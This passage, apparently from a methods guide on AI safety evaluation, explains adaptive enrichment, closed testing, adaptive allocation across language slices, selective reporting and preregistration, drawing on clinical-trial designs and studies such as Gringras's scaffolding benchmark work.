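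*SafeStart* (2026) plans its three-arm comparison better. It studies models that activate only some of their internal sub-networks, called experts, for each piece of text. Running fewer experts saves computing power but can make a model less safe. The study compares the original model, a version with about two thirds of the usual number of active experts, and the same reduced version with a safety intervention. The researchers fixed three analyses before generating any responses on a new set of prompts. One tests whether the version with the intervention is at most 3 points less safe than the original, and another uses Holm's correction across three models. An earlier part of the study was less strict, because the researchers chose its family of tests and its margin after two models had run.

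Early stopping is more common in tests of general ability. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to results from 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once a model's score was accurate to within 2.5 points reduced the testing needed by 80%. The paper's framework also includes rules for stopping when continuing would be futile or when a difference is too small to matter, but it doesn't correct for comparing several models. Gao and colleagues do correct for this, and their always-valid method settled 41 of the 45 pairwise comparisons among ten models on GSM8K after two complete runs.

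The savings depend on how different the systems are. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that distinguishing models with similar scores may require almost the full benchmark, and that testing in stages can take longer even when it uses fewer answers. Safety interventions often have small effects in rare slices, so the savings would probably be smaller than the 80% reported for general scores.

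## Redirecting an evaluation toward particular slices

A developer can also use an interim look to decide which slices receive the remaining items. If early results suggest that a filter works mainly on Thai requests, the developer could draw all the remaining items from Thai requests. This is adaptive enrichment if the developer follows a rule fixed in advance.

Burnett and colleagues describe TAPPAS, a trial of adding an antibody to the drug pazopanib to treat angiosarcoma, a rare cancer. Researchers had some evidence that skin tumours were more sensitive to the antibody. At the interim analysis, the monitoring committee could recommend one of three planned options: continue recruiting patients with skin or non-skin tumours to a total of 124, do the same to a total of 200, or recruit only patients with skin tumours from then on, to a total of 170. The trial continued with both types, ended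 with 128 patients and found no benefit from the antibody.

### A two-stage test in three languages

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 200 items each in English, Swahili and Thai, and runs every item with and without the filter. The plan sets a rule for the interim look:

- If the pooled effect is an improvement of at least 2 points, test 200 new items in each language.
- Otherwise, if the best slice shows an improvement of at least 2 points, test 600 new items in that language only.
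- Otherwise, stop.

The first stage gives these results, with each language weighted equally in the pooled effect. The p-values are one-sided, so only improvements count as evidence, and the usual threshold for such a test is 2.5%.

| | English | Swahili | Thai | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (points) | −0.5 | +0.5 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Standard error | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

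Under the rule, the developer continues in Thai only. The 600 new items show an effect of −2.0 points with a p-value of 0.03.

The developer chose Thai because its first 200 items looked good, and some of that was probably luck. The simplest analysis, which treats all 800 Thai items as one sample and gives an effect of −2.25 points, therefore probably overstates the improvement. If the filter did nothing in any language and the developer always continued in the best-looking one, the estimated effect in the chosen language would average about −1.5 points on the first 200 items and zero on the 600 new ones, so the combined estimate would average −0.4. With only 200 new items, it would average −0.8. An ordinary test on the 800 items would find a false improvement about 5% of the time, twice the permitted rate.

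### Combining the stages

The inverse-normal method avoids this by combining p-values instead of items. It converts each stage's p-value to a $z$-score and takes a weighted sum:

$$Z = w_1\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_1) + w_2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_2), \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function that turns a probability into a $z$-score. The developer has to fix the weights before the first stage. Both stages have 600 items in total, so equal weights of $1/\sqrt{2}$ are natural. The p-values of 0.04 and 0.03 correspond to $z$-scores of 1.75 and 1.88, and

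$$Z = \frac{1.75 + 1.88}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.57$$

which gives a combined p-value of about 0.005. The method works because the second stage uses new items. If the filter does nothing in Thai, the second $z$-score follows the same distribution whatever the first stage showed, even though the first stage determined which slice to test.

The p-value of 0.005 would be correct if Thai had been the only candidate. However, the developer could also have claimed an effect in English, in Swahili or on average. Closed testing accounts for all four possible claims. Before claiming that the filter works in Thai, the developer must reject all eight combinations of "no effect" statements that include the one about Thai.

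For the combination "no effect in Swahili or Thai," a Bonferroni correction for two statements doubles the smaller first-stage p-value from 0.04 to 0.08. The second stage tested only Thai, so its p-value stays at 0.03, and the combined p-value is 0.010. For all four statements together, the first-stage p-value is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 and the combined p-value is 0.021. This is the highest of the eight combined p-values and is below 0.025, so the developer can claim an effect in Thai. With one more language in the first stage, the highest would have been 0.027 and the claim would have failed.

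Closed testing limits false claims because one of the combinations it tests contains exactly the true "no effect" statements. Any false claim requires rejecting that combination, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

The result is a valid test but not an unbiased estimate of the effect. The new items alone give an unbiased estimate of −2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to +0.1. Because that interval narrowly includes zero, the claim of an improvement depends on using both stages.

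Enrichment also makes estimates in the other slices less precise. A fixed test with the same total of 1,200 items would have had 400 in each language, with a standard error of about 1.3 points in each. The enriched test has only 200 items in English and an interval from −4.0 to +3.0, so a developer who deploys the filter in every language would know little about harm in English. For a safety test, it may be more useful to reverse the rule and send extra items to slices that show possible harm.

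### The draft guideline on adaptive trials

Drug regulators are working on a common standard for these designs. On 25 June 2025, the ICH endorsed a draft guideline, E20 *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, for consultation (ICH, 2025). It covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, and it allows changes at an interim analysis if the trial plan specified them. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, a trade-press article, the draft's main principles concern control of false positives, suitable estimates of the effect and the integrity of the trial. The draft also gives enrichment designs more recognition than earlier guidance did.

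Drug companies broadly welcomed the draft but objected to having to justify choosing an adaptive design, since a fixed design seems to need less justification (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The requirement is reasonable where an adaptive design makes the result harder to interpret, as it does for English in the example above.

E20 was apparently still a draft in early October 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists only one final guideline from the ICH's June 2026 assembly, and it concerns good clinical practice. The next assembly is on 17 and 18 November 2026.

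### Shifting the allocation continuously

Adaptive enrichment changes a trial's design once or twice, whereas response-adaptive randomisation adjusts the chance of receiving each treatment throughout the trial, so that more patients receive whatever seems to work. In a version from 1933, the chance of receiving a treatment is proportional to the current probability that it is the best one. Computer scientists study similar problems, which they call multi-armed bandits after a gambler choosing which of several slot machines to play next.

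Burnett and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial that updated its assignment probabilities after every patient. Remission followed in ten of the 18 patients given the standard drug combination, three of the 11 given one new combination, and none of the five given another. Few patients received the treatment that looked worst, but this also meant the trial produced little evidence about it. If that treatment's true remission rate had been 30%, there would still have been a 17% chance of seeing no remissions in five patients.

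Much of the case for adaptive randomisation, as for early stopping, is that it benefits patients, so it is less useful for benchmark items. In a trial with two arms, it needs more patients than an equal split, and in a safety evaluation it would also lose the advantage of pairing. Evaluators therefore have more reason to shift the allocation between slices than between an intervention and its baseline. An exception is a live test on users, where the developer has a reason to expose fewer people to the worse version.

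### Allocations for three different goals

The best allocation depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate the average effect as precisely as possible, the number of items in slice $k$ should follow

$$n_k \propto w_k\,\sigma_k$$

where $w_k$ is the slice's weight in the average and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences in that slice. A slice with twice the weight or twice the noise gets twice as many items.

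To find the best of several interventions, the developer should stop running those that are clearly behind and compare the leaders directly. The developer then needs the baseline arm only to show that the winner is better than no intervention. To find the slice where an intervention does worst, the developer should add new items to the slices that could still be the worst, even if they have little weight in the average.

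Suppose a developer has 3,000 new items to spread over English, Swahili, Thai and Arabic, which have 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the weight. All four are equally noisy, and an interim look suggested possible harm from a filter in Thai and Arabic:

| Goal | Versions to run | English | Swahili | Thai | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the filter | Filter and baseline | 2,100 | 450 | 300 | 150 |
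| Best intervention on average | The two leading interventions | 2,100 | 450 | 300 | 150 |
| Worst slice for the filter | Filter and baseline | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

If the versions disagree on 6.5% of items, the first allocation estimates the average effect with a standard error of 0.47 points, but the standard error for Arabic is 2.1 points. The last allocation reduces the standard error for Arabic to 0.66 points but does not improve the estimates for English and Swahili. Giving each language 750 items would be a compromise, with standard errors of 0.67 points for the average and 0.93 points for Arabic.

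If the goal is to find every slice where harm exceeds a set margin, rather than only the worst slice, new items are most useful in the slices with estimates closest to the margin. With a margin of 2 points, a slice with a clear harm of 10 points needs no more testing, but a slice with an estimated harm of 2 points could fall on either side. For either goal, an unlucky first sample can hide a harmful slice, so it makes sense to reserve some items for every slice.

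### Matching treatments to groups

Xu, Trippa and colleagues (2014), in *Subgroup-Based Adaptive (SUBA) Designs for Multi-Arm Biomarker Trials*, address a harder version of the first problem, in which the best treatment differs between groups and nobody knows the groups in advance. Their design, SUBA, works in four steps:

1. Assign the first patients to the treatments at random, with equal chances.
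2. Consider many ways of dividing patients by their biomarkers (measurements such as protein levels), with up to eight groups in each. Calculate how probable each division is given the results so far.
3. Predict a new patient's chance of responding to each treatment, averaged over the possible divisions, and assign the treatment with the highest prediction. Repeat this for every patient, dropping any treatment that is predicted to be worst for all biomarker values.
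4. At the end, report the division that best summarises the results and the best treatment for each group.

The researchers simulated trials with three treatments and 300 patients, of whom the first 100 received equal randomisation. They ran 1,000 trials in each of six scenarios and compared SUBA with equal randomisation throughout, with adaptive randomisation in three predefined groups, and with a regression model. The table gives the average number of the last 200 patients who received the best treatment for them, calculated from the published results:

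| Scenario | Equal | Adaptive, fixed groups | Regression | SUBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One treatment is best for everyone | 67 | 83 | 119 | 177 |
| Best treatment depends on one biomarker | 67 | 67 | 67 | 146 |
| Best treatment depends on three biomarkers | 67 | 70 | 67 | 121 |
| Two treatments are close and one is much worse | 67 | 86 | 100 | 102 |

Adaptive randomisation was no better than equal randomisation in the second scenario because the researchers deliberately gave it groups based on the wrong biomarker. The table therefore doesn't show that SUBA would beat adaptive randomisation with well-chosen groups. The regression was similarly handicapped because it assumed that the same treatment was best for everyone. The main lesson for a developer is that shifting items between slices helps little if the slices don't correspond to real differences in the effect.

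SUBA is also better at treating the patients in the trial than at showing how the treatments compare. In the first scenario, it ranked the best treatment above the second-best in 75% of trials after 100 patients, 84% after 200 and 88% after 300. The percentage rose slowly partly because only about 19 of the last 200 patients received the second-best treatment.

Real trials may gain less from adaptive randomisation than simulated ones. Xu and colleagues discuss BATTLE, a lung cancer trial that sorted patients into five biomarker groups and used adaptive randomisation to choose among four drug treatments. Patients responded slightly less often in the adaptive phase than in the initial phase with equal randomisation. The researchers suggest that the kind of patients enrolled, or the way outcomes were measured, may have changed over time.

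### Finding the groups that benefit

Curth, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Adaptive Identification of Populations with Treatment Benefit in Clinical Trials*, look for all the groups that a single treatment helps. They argue that searching for the single best group is the wrong goal, because a doctor would want to treat everyone who benefits. They propose two methods, both with always-valid confidence intervals.

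The first, AdaGGI, looks for individual groups that benefit. It recruits next from the group whose interval has the highest lower end, which is usually the group closest to a proven benefit. The second, AdaGCPI, looks for a set of groups that benefits on average. It starts with all groups, recruits equally from each, and removes the least promising ones until the average benefit in the rest is clear.

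The researchers compared these with an earlier design that has a single interim look halfway through. Each simulated trial had three equal groups and a budget of 800 pairs of patients, and positive effects are benefits here. The cells give the share of 1,000 trials that declared a success and the average share of the budget used:

| True benefit in the three groups (points) | One interim look | AdaGGI | AdaGCPI |
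|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2.6%, 74% | 0%, 64% | 0%, 49% |
| −20, 0, 20 | 99.3%, 64% | 97.9%, 63% | 95%, 61% |
| 0, 10, 30 | 100%, 50% | 99%, 55% | 89%, 89% |
| 30, 30, 30 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 49% | 100%, 17% |

When all groups benefited strongly, AdaGCPI used about a third as many patients as the design with one look. AdaGGI was quicker to find a first group. In the third row, it did so after 29% of the budget on average, before the other design had its only look. But when the benefits were about 0, 5 and 10 points, the design with one look declared success in 67% of trials, AdaGGI in 13% and AdaGCPI in 7%. The new methods discard groups whose benefit seems below a chosen minimum, here 20 points, and their confidence intervals are wider than necessary. Safety interventions often have effects of only a few points, and a minimum of 2 points would take roughly 100 times as many observations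 as a minimum of 20.

AdaGCPI has a more serious drawback for safety. It only requires the selected groups to benefit on average, so a group with no benefit can stay in the set if the others benefit enough. In simulations with ten groups, this happened most when many groups benefited, and it stopped when the remaining groups suffered a harm as large as the others' benefit. A developer who used this method could truthfully claim that a filter works across a chosen set of languages even if it has no effect, or does slight harm, in one of them.

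Both methods assume that outcomes arrive immediately and that every group has an unlimited supply of patients. The first assumption is more realistic for language models than for patients, but the second is less realistic because a benchmark may have only a few dozen items in a rare slice.

*Adaptive Experiment Design with Synthetic Controls* (Hüyük, Qian and van der Schaar, 2024) proposes a design called Syntax for an exploratory trial that comes before a confirmatory one. At each step, Syntax finds the group whose effect is hardest to classify as positive or negative, then recruits the patient whose data would help most to classify it. That patient may come from a different group, because Syntax builds a "synthetic control" for each group from a weighted combination of untreated patients in all groups, with the weights chosen to match the group's measurements before treatment.

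In simulations with 25 groups and 200 patients, Syntax identified 85.6% of the groups that benefited and wrongly selected 14.6% of those that didn't. A conventional randomised trial identified 80.7% and wrongly selected 19.5%, and it needed 400 patients to match Syntax. These conditions favoured synthetic controls. When hidden differences between groups mattered more after treatment than before, Syntax did no better than an adaptive design without synthetic controls, which identified 82.6% and wrongly selected 17.6%. When there were too many hidden factors for its model, Syntax identified 73.1% of the groups that benefited, fewer than the conventional trial.

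AI evaluations would probably gain less, because a synthetic control replaces a missing comparison and a developer can run the actual baseline on every item. The remaining gain would come from choosing slices adaptively, which on its own improved each rate by only about 2 points at 200 patients. A design that wrongly selects one in seven of the groups that an intervention doesn't help also needs a separate confirmation.

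### Changes to the model during a test

Providers of hosted models can update them while a test is running. Gringras's study, for example, ended up with answers from two versions of Gemini. An update does most damage when the allocation between arms changes as well. Suppose a filter has no effect, and the provider's update halves the unsafe rate between two stages. An adaptive rule has meanwhile shifted most of the runs to the filter:

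| | Unsafe without the filter | Unsafe with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60 of 500 (12%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| After the update | 12 of 200 (6%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Total | 72 of 700 (10.3%) | 108 of 1,300 (8.3%) |

As with a changing mix of requests, the totals show an improvement that doesn't exist, while comparing the arms within each stage gives the correct effect of zero. If an update comes in the middle of a stage, running both arms on each item at about the same time prevents the same error.

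Even then, if the model changes between stages, a significant inverse-normal test shows only that the intervention worked on at least one of the two versions, which might be the one that no longer exists. Developers can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed, dated version of the model where the provider offers one. They can also rerun some of the first stage's baseline items during the second, but this is a fairly weak check. If 10% of answers change between runs by chance, 300 repeated items give a standard error of 1.8 points, so the check would reliably detect only a shift of 5 points or more in the unsafe rate.

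### Items that run out

The second stage of an AI evaluation needs new items, just as the second stage of a clinical trial recruits new patients. Running the same items again breaks the assumption that the stages are independent. Suppose the filter has no effect on Thai requests in general but happened to help on the 200 in the first stage. If the model gives the same answers again, the p-value will again be 0.04. The inverse-normal method will combine the two p-values into 0.007, although the second stage added no information.

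Avoiding reuse can take a lot of extra writing. In the three-language example, the second stage might need 600 new items in any one of the languages. A developer who prepared them all beforehand would write 2,400 items, including those for the first stage, and use only 1,200. Writing the new items after the interim look takes less work, but the writers should follow the same instructions as before and not know the first results. Otherwise the new Thai items may differ from the old ones in ways that favour the filter.

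Shortened tests create the opposite problem, because they can leave a rare slice with almost no items. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 2,000 items are about one rare kind of request. A random tenth of the benchmark would contain two of them on average and none about 12% of the time. Even if every response in the slice went from safe to unsafe, the unsafe rate on the full benchmark would rise by only 1 point. The 2.5-point stopping rule that Arviv and colleagues used for general ability would be too coarse to detect that change.

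Setting a minimum number of items per slice prevents rare slices from disappearing. Keeping all 20 rare items and drawing the other 180 from the rest of the benchmark would still cut the test by 90%. The rare slice would then make up 10% of the items, so the developer would need to restore its original weight of 1% when calculating the pooled effect. Twenty items can reveal a complete failure of an intervention, but not a moderate one. If the true unsafe rate in the slice were 10%, all 20 responses would still be safe about 12% of the time.

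## Selective reporting and how to prevent it

Statistical tests cover only the comparisons that a developer publishes. If a developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes ten, the report can mislead even if every calculation on those ten is correct.

Suppose a safety prompt has no effect on average, but its measured effects on 20 benchmarks have a standard deviation of 2 points, partly because of noise and partly because the prompt helps on some benchmarks and hurts on others. The developer publishes only the ten most favourable results, which show an average improvement of about 1.5 points. A reader who treats these ten as a fair sample would calculate a standard error of 2/√10 = 0.63 points and a $z$ of about 2.4, or a p-value of about 0.015. If the developer repeated this with new sets of 20 benchmarks, the published results would be significant at the 5% level about 70% of the time.

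The result looks even stronger if the reader estimates the spread from only the published results. The ten best results have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with 2 for all 20, so their average is nearly four times its apparent standard error. The ten unpublished results would average a harm of 1.5 points.

### Why more benchmarks don't help

A result on 50 benchmarks is not necessarily more trustworthy than a result on five if researchers choose which results to publish, as Komiyama and Maehara (2018) prove in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*. Researchers who hide slightly more than half of their results and publish enough of the rest can nearly always show a significant improvement where none exists. When they hide half, the published average stays about 0.8 standard deviations from zero no matter how many benchmarks they ran, but the average they need for significance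 falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number published.

Hiding fewer results also works if there are enough benchmarks. The table gives the typical $z$ for an intervention with no average effect, and a value above 1.96 is significant:

| Benchmarks run | Worst tenth hidden | Worst quarter hidden | Worst half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
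| 400 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11.3 |

Few developers run 400 benchmarks, but a single benchmark with labels for language, harm type and format can easily have hundreds of slices. The slices overlap, so the numbers in the table wouldn't apply exactly, but leaving out a tenth of the slices could still matter.

Komiyama and Maehara consider two remedies. One is a stricter p-value, calculated as if the developers had published their best results. In the example with 20 benchmarks, the ten published results would need an average improvement of about 2.4 points to pass, compared with 1.0 in an ordinary one-sided test. This penalises honest developers who ran only ten benchmarks, and it requires knowing how many benchmarks were run, which a selective report conceals.

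Their preferred remedy is an inspector who tests the method on freshly drawn benchmarks and compares the two averages. If the authors published $N_P$ results with an average improvement of $\hat\mu_P$, and the inspector obtained $N_I$ results with an average of $\hat\mu_I$, the test is

$$Z = \frac{\hat\mu_P - \hat\mu_I}{\sigma\sqrt{1/N_P + 1/N_I}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between benchmarks. With ten published and ten fresh benchmarks, the expected gap in the example is 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.9, so the inspector would detect the selection only about half of the time. If the developer had published 50 results out of 100 and the inspector had run 50 new benchmarks, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the inspector would almost always detect it. Publishing more results does help once someone checks them. The fresh benchmarks also provide an unbiased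 estimate of the effect.

To demonstrate the problem, the researchers compared two standard classification methods, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, on 66 datasets. The trees did better on average. But on the five datasets where logistic regression had the largest advantage, it appeared to be the better method, with a p-value of about 0.0026. An inspector who drew five of the 66 datasets at random detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials. Detection was easier here than in the safety example because the five published results were so extreme.

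The inspector's benchmarks must come from the same population as the developer's, which is hard to ensure for safety tests because nobody has a complete list of safety benchmarks to draw from. A developer whose results failed the check could argue that the inspector had picked unusually hard benchmarks. Agreeing beforehand on the source of the fresh benchmarks would weaken that argument.

### A bad method that won 20 times out of 20

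*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows how convincing a selective report can look. The archive contains datasets for classifying time series, such as recordings of heartbeats. A simple baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar series in the training data. The paper includes a mock report in which an invented competitor, FQT, beats this baseline on all 20 datasets, lowering the error rate by 0.8 to 6.8 points. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, FQT would have about a one in a million chance of winning all 20.

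FQT, or "First Quarter Truncation," discards the first quarter of every series and then does the same as the baseline. Every number in the mock report was true, but across all 85 datasets then in the archive, FQT beat the baseline by at least 1 point on 19 and lost or drew on 66. On one medical dataset, its accuracy fell by 23 points.

From about 2006 to 2011, the archive's managers gave access only to researchers who informally promised to test on every dataset. Some still tested on only a subset, and may have left the archive out of their citations to avoid attention. Promises that nobody can check are therefore weak protection against selective reporting.

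Authors often say they lack the space to report everything, but Dau and colleagues reply that one scatter plot can show any number of datasets, with the details in an online spreadsheet. A safety report could plot each slice's unsafe rate with the intervention against the rate without it. Dau and colleagues accept that testing on a subset can be reasonable, and they praise a paper for explaining that it used 17 datasets with relatively few cases because its algorithm was slow.

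### Slices are one choice among several

A developer who reports every slice can still choose how to score and combine the results. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) examines such choices in a comparison of 13 methods for predicting survival on 18 cancer datasets. Dividing the datasets into larger and smaller ones by each of four characteristics, such as the number of patients, gives eight overlapping groups. There are also two performance measures and four ways to fill in results when a method fails to run. These options allow 8 × 2 × 4 = 64 analyses before anyone decides how to combine results across datasets into a ranking.

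Nießl and colleagues worry that a researcher who expects a certain result may find reasons to prefer the measure that produces it. They doubt that many researchers intend to cheat. Changing the measure can be legitimate if the original turns out to be meaningless, but a reader of the finished study can't tell when the researchers chose the measure.

Scoring rules can matter as much as slices in safety tests. In Afrasyab's medical study, using a second judge almost halved the measured effect of the cautious prompt. Gringras checked five exploratory findings with both keyword rules and a language-model judge. The keyword rules would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, they flagged 39.3% of the intermediate steps in one test as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%.

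Even testers with no intervention to promote can get different results from the same benchmark. Gringras's February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes how government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model. Their scores differed because they extracted answers differently and set different limits on response length. A developer who tried all three setups could have published only the most favourable score without leaving out any slice of the benchmark.

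### Writing down the plan

Preregistration is a dated public record of the hypotheses, slices and analyses, made before the researchers see the data. For a safety prompt, the main decisions might be:

| Decision | Example of a registered rule | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slices | Report English, Swahili, Thai and Arabic, whatever the results | Publish only the languages where the prompt worked |
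| Weights | Weight each language by its share of last month's requests | Choose weights that turn a harmful pooled effect into a beneficial one |
| Margin | A slice fails unless the data rule out harm of 2 points | Set the margin at 3 points after finding an upper limit of 2.7 |
| Exclusions | Remove an item from both arms only after a network failure | Drop runs that mention a test, so that a useless intervention appears to work |

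The plan also has to specify the model version, the judge and its instructions, the number of items and any rule for stopping early. For example, "We will test these 200 items in each of these four languages and publish all four effects" leaves very few choices open, unlike "We will test several languages."

Researchers can depart from a registered plan if they find a mistake in it or the provider withdraws the model, but they have to disclose the change. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper and judge whether the change favored the researchers.

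### What Gringras registered

Gringras wrote that preregistration was "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation," which is slightly too strong because Fukui also preregistered a test. Gringras's study has one of the most detailed public records of a plan and the departures from it. He registered his hypotheses, scoring rules, equivalence margin and statistical model with the Open Science Framework, an online service that dates and stores research plans.

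The October 2026 version of the paper lists four predictions for particular benchmarks:

| Prediction | Result | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| A critic will reduce sycophancy | Resistance to the user's opinion rose by 2.1 points | Yes |
| The configurations will produce more "cannot be determined" answers to ambiguous bias questions | The critic clearly did, but ReAct did not | No |
| A critic will increase wrongful refusals | They rose from 30.9% to 32.0% (p = 0.10) | No |
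| Truthfulness will not change | It rose by 4.1 points with the critic and fell by 19.3 under map-reduce | No |

The February post says that three of five predictions failed. It also includes a prediction that safety would decline smoothly as configurations became more complex, but the average stayed almost level for the first three configurations and then dropped sharply for map-reduce.

The failed prediction about truthfulness shows why the registration is useful. The critic's largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which Gringras had chosen because he expected no change there. Without the registration, an author could have claimed to have expected the gain, since the critic's instructions included looking for false content. Because readers can see that the gain was a surprise, they know that it is worth testing again and that it is weaker evidence for a theory about critics than a predicted gain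 would be.

Gringras departed from the plan in several ways. He found that the registered "sycophancy" questions tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses a certain kind of network. He kept them as a control and added real sycophancy questions in an addendum to the registration. The one confirmed prediction therefore concerns a benchmark that was not in the original plan.

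He also replaced the registered statistical model, which would have estimated a separate difficulty for each item, with an ordinary logistic regression whose standard errors allow for repeated use of the same items. Both methods are reasonable, but he did not fit a matching version of the registered model, so readers can't see how much the change mattered. It is unlikely to affect the large map-reduce result, but it might affect the small losses with ReAct and the critic, whose p-values are 0.017 after correction.

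Other departures include adding a sixth model, Mistral Large 2, and mistakenly limiting all configurations to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) per response when the plan allowed some of them 2,048. Four of the list's nine entries concern early departures that Gringras has since corrected, such as using keyword rules instead of the language-model judge he had registered.

The follow-up experiment on the wording of the critic's instructions departed further from its own registration. Gringras omitted the registered tests and reused 600 items from the main study, although the plan specified new ones.

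### What the 18 and 384 analyses show

A specification curve shows the result under many reasonable combinations of analysis choices. The researcher runs every combination, sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks which choices produced each one. Readers can then see whether a finding depends on a particular choice.

Gringras identified 29 choices in advance. Even with only two options for each, they would allow more than 500 million combinations, so any practical curve covers a small selection. His main curve has 18 analyses and varies three choices:

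- benchmarks: all four, all except sycophancy, or all except the refusal benchmark
- models: all six, all except Opus, or all except DeepSeek
- unreadable answers: count them as unsafe or drop them

Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all 18 analyses, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73, where values below 1 mean fewer safe responses. The critic's effect was significant in 15 analyses and ReAct's in 12, so the significance of these smaller effects depends on which benchmarks, models and answers the analysis includes.

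However, the curve never leaves out TruthfulQA, where map-reduce did the most damage. It leaves out only two benchmarks, where map-reduce had almost no effect or made models look safer, so removing either makes the pooled loss larger. Based on the published results for each benchmark, removing TruthfulQA would shrink the loss from 7.3 points to roughly 1.5. Someone reading "18 out of 18" could easily miss how much the size of the loss depends on one benchmark.

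The second, exploratory curve has 384 analyses, which vary nine choices for five of the models. Map-reduce reduced safety in 249 of the 256 analyses that include it, significantly so in 233. The critic's result is much less stable. The main analysis found that it caused a small but significant loss of safety, but in 74.2% of the analyses in this curve it significantly *improved* safety. A paper that reported only one analysis could have supported either conclusion.

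Neither percentage is the probability that a finding is true, because all the analyses use the same responses, some choices are more defensible than others, and a researcher can raise the percentage by adding variations that favour the result. A useful curve for a safety intervention would show analyses that omit each slice in turn, including the one that contributes most to the conclusion, and analyses that use several different weightings.

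The curve also depends on the standard errors used in each analysis. Gringras's first version ignored that the same items appeared in every configuration. Correcting this changed 13 of the 54 results in the main curve from non-significant to significant, and none changed the other way. The corrected method is more precise because, like a paired analysis, it compares configurations on identical items.

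### What changed between February and October

Preregistration doesn't protect a study from mistakes in its data or scoring. Several numbers changed considerably between the February post and the October version, although they come from the same project:

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a composite safety score (0 to 1) | 0.000 | 0.251 |
| 95% interval for that reliability | 0 to 0.752 | 0 to 0.879 |
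| Safe answers on bias questions, multiple choice | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers on bias questions, open-ended | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gap between the two formats | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Direct answers that resisted sycophancy | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| Loss of safety under map-reduce | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |

The reliability changed because Gringras excluded the sycophancy answers from the older Gemini model, which left complete results for only five models. The October paper still gets a reliability of 0.00 on the data before exclusions. Other defensible calculations give 0.37 and 0.58. Removing answers from the wrong model was clearly right, but no one could have known when writing a plan that the provider would supply the wrong model.

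The post had concluded from the estimate of zero that reporting each benchmark separately was "a mathematical necessity." The October version claims only that the data can't show whether a composite score is reliable. This weaker claim would have been right in February too, because the interval already ran from 0 to 0.752.

The format gap, the post's most striking example of a format effect, shrank by more than two thirds. The change comes entirely from the multiple-choice scores, and the October version doesn't appear to explain it. One possible cause is a change in how the program extracts answers. For one model, the paper reports that taking the last answer in a response instead of an earlier one raised accuracy on bias questions from 76.7% to 93.0%.

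The format experiment's status also changed. The post called it a separately preregistered confirmatory study that had passed 18 tests with no failures. The October version calls it exploratory because many of the tests had no independently dated record of their rules, although Gringras fixed the design before collecting data. An AI model also did some of the checks without blinding. An author's statement that a study was preregistered is therefore worth checking against the registry.

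The map-reduce result, a main registered comparison, did not change when Gringras corrected the errors. The loss was much larger than most of those errors, so registration may not be why the result held.

Reading the models' responses exposed two other mistakes. One program searched for a single capital letter as the answer and sometimes picked up the word "I" at the start of a sentence. This created a 48-point gap between two software frameworks, which fell to 15 points once the error was fixed. Another program left the answer options out of the bias questions, so models never chose "unknown," which looked like a large increase in bias. The specification curve hadn't revealed the first error. Reading a sample of the prompts and responses from each arm and slice takes little effort, and a statistical plan can't replace it.

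### What to report

A report on a safety intervention should let readers reconstruct what the developer examined as well as what the developer concluded. It needs at least six things:

1. Every slice examined, including those with unfavourable or uncertain results.
2. The number of items in each slice, and the number of separate questions if some are translations or paraphrases.
3. The unsafe rate in both arms. An effect of −2 points could be a fall from 40% to 38% or from 2% to zero.
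4. A test of the difference between slices for any claim that the intervention works better in one than in another.
5. Every exclusion, with its reason and the number removed from each arm, and the result with those items restored where possible.
6. The original plan, with each analysis marked as planned or exploratory.

For the first invented example, with 800 English and 200 Swahili requests, most of this fits in one table. Suppose the developer also noticed afterwards that the prompt seemed to work well on long requests:

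| Slice | Items | Unsafe without the prompt | Unsafe with the prompt | Effect (95% interval) | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 12.0% | 9.5% | −2.5 (−4.1 to −0.9) | Yes |
| English | 800 | 12.0% | 9.0% | −3.0 (−4.8 to −1.2) | Yes |
| Swahili | 200 | 12.0% | 11.5% | −0.5 (−4.0 to +3.0) | Yes |
| Long requests | 120 | 20.0% | 12.5% | −7.5 (−13.2 to −1.8) | No |

The difference between English and Swahili is −2.5 points, with an interval from −6.4 to +1.4. The most impressive result is the unplanned one, and without the last column, readers would have no reason to trust it less than the others.

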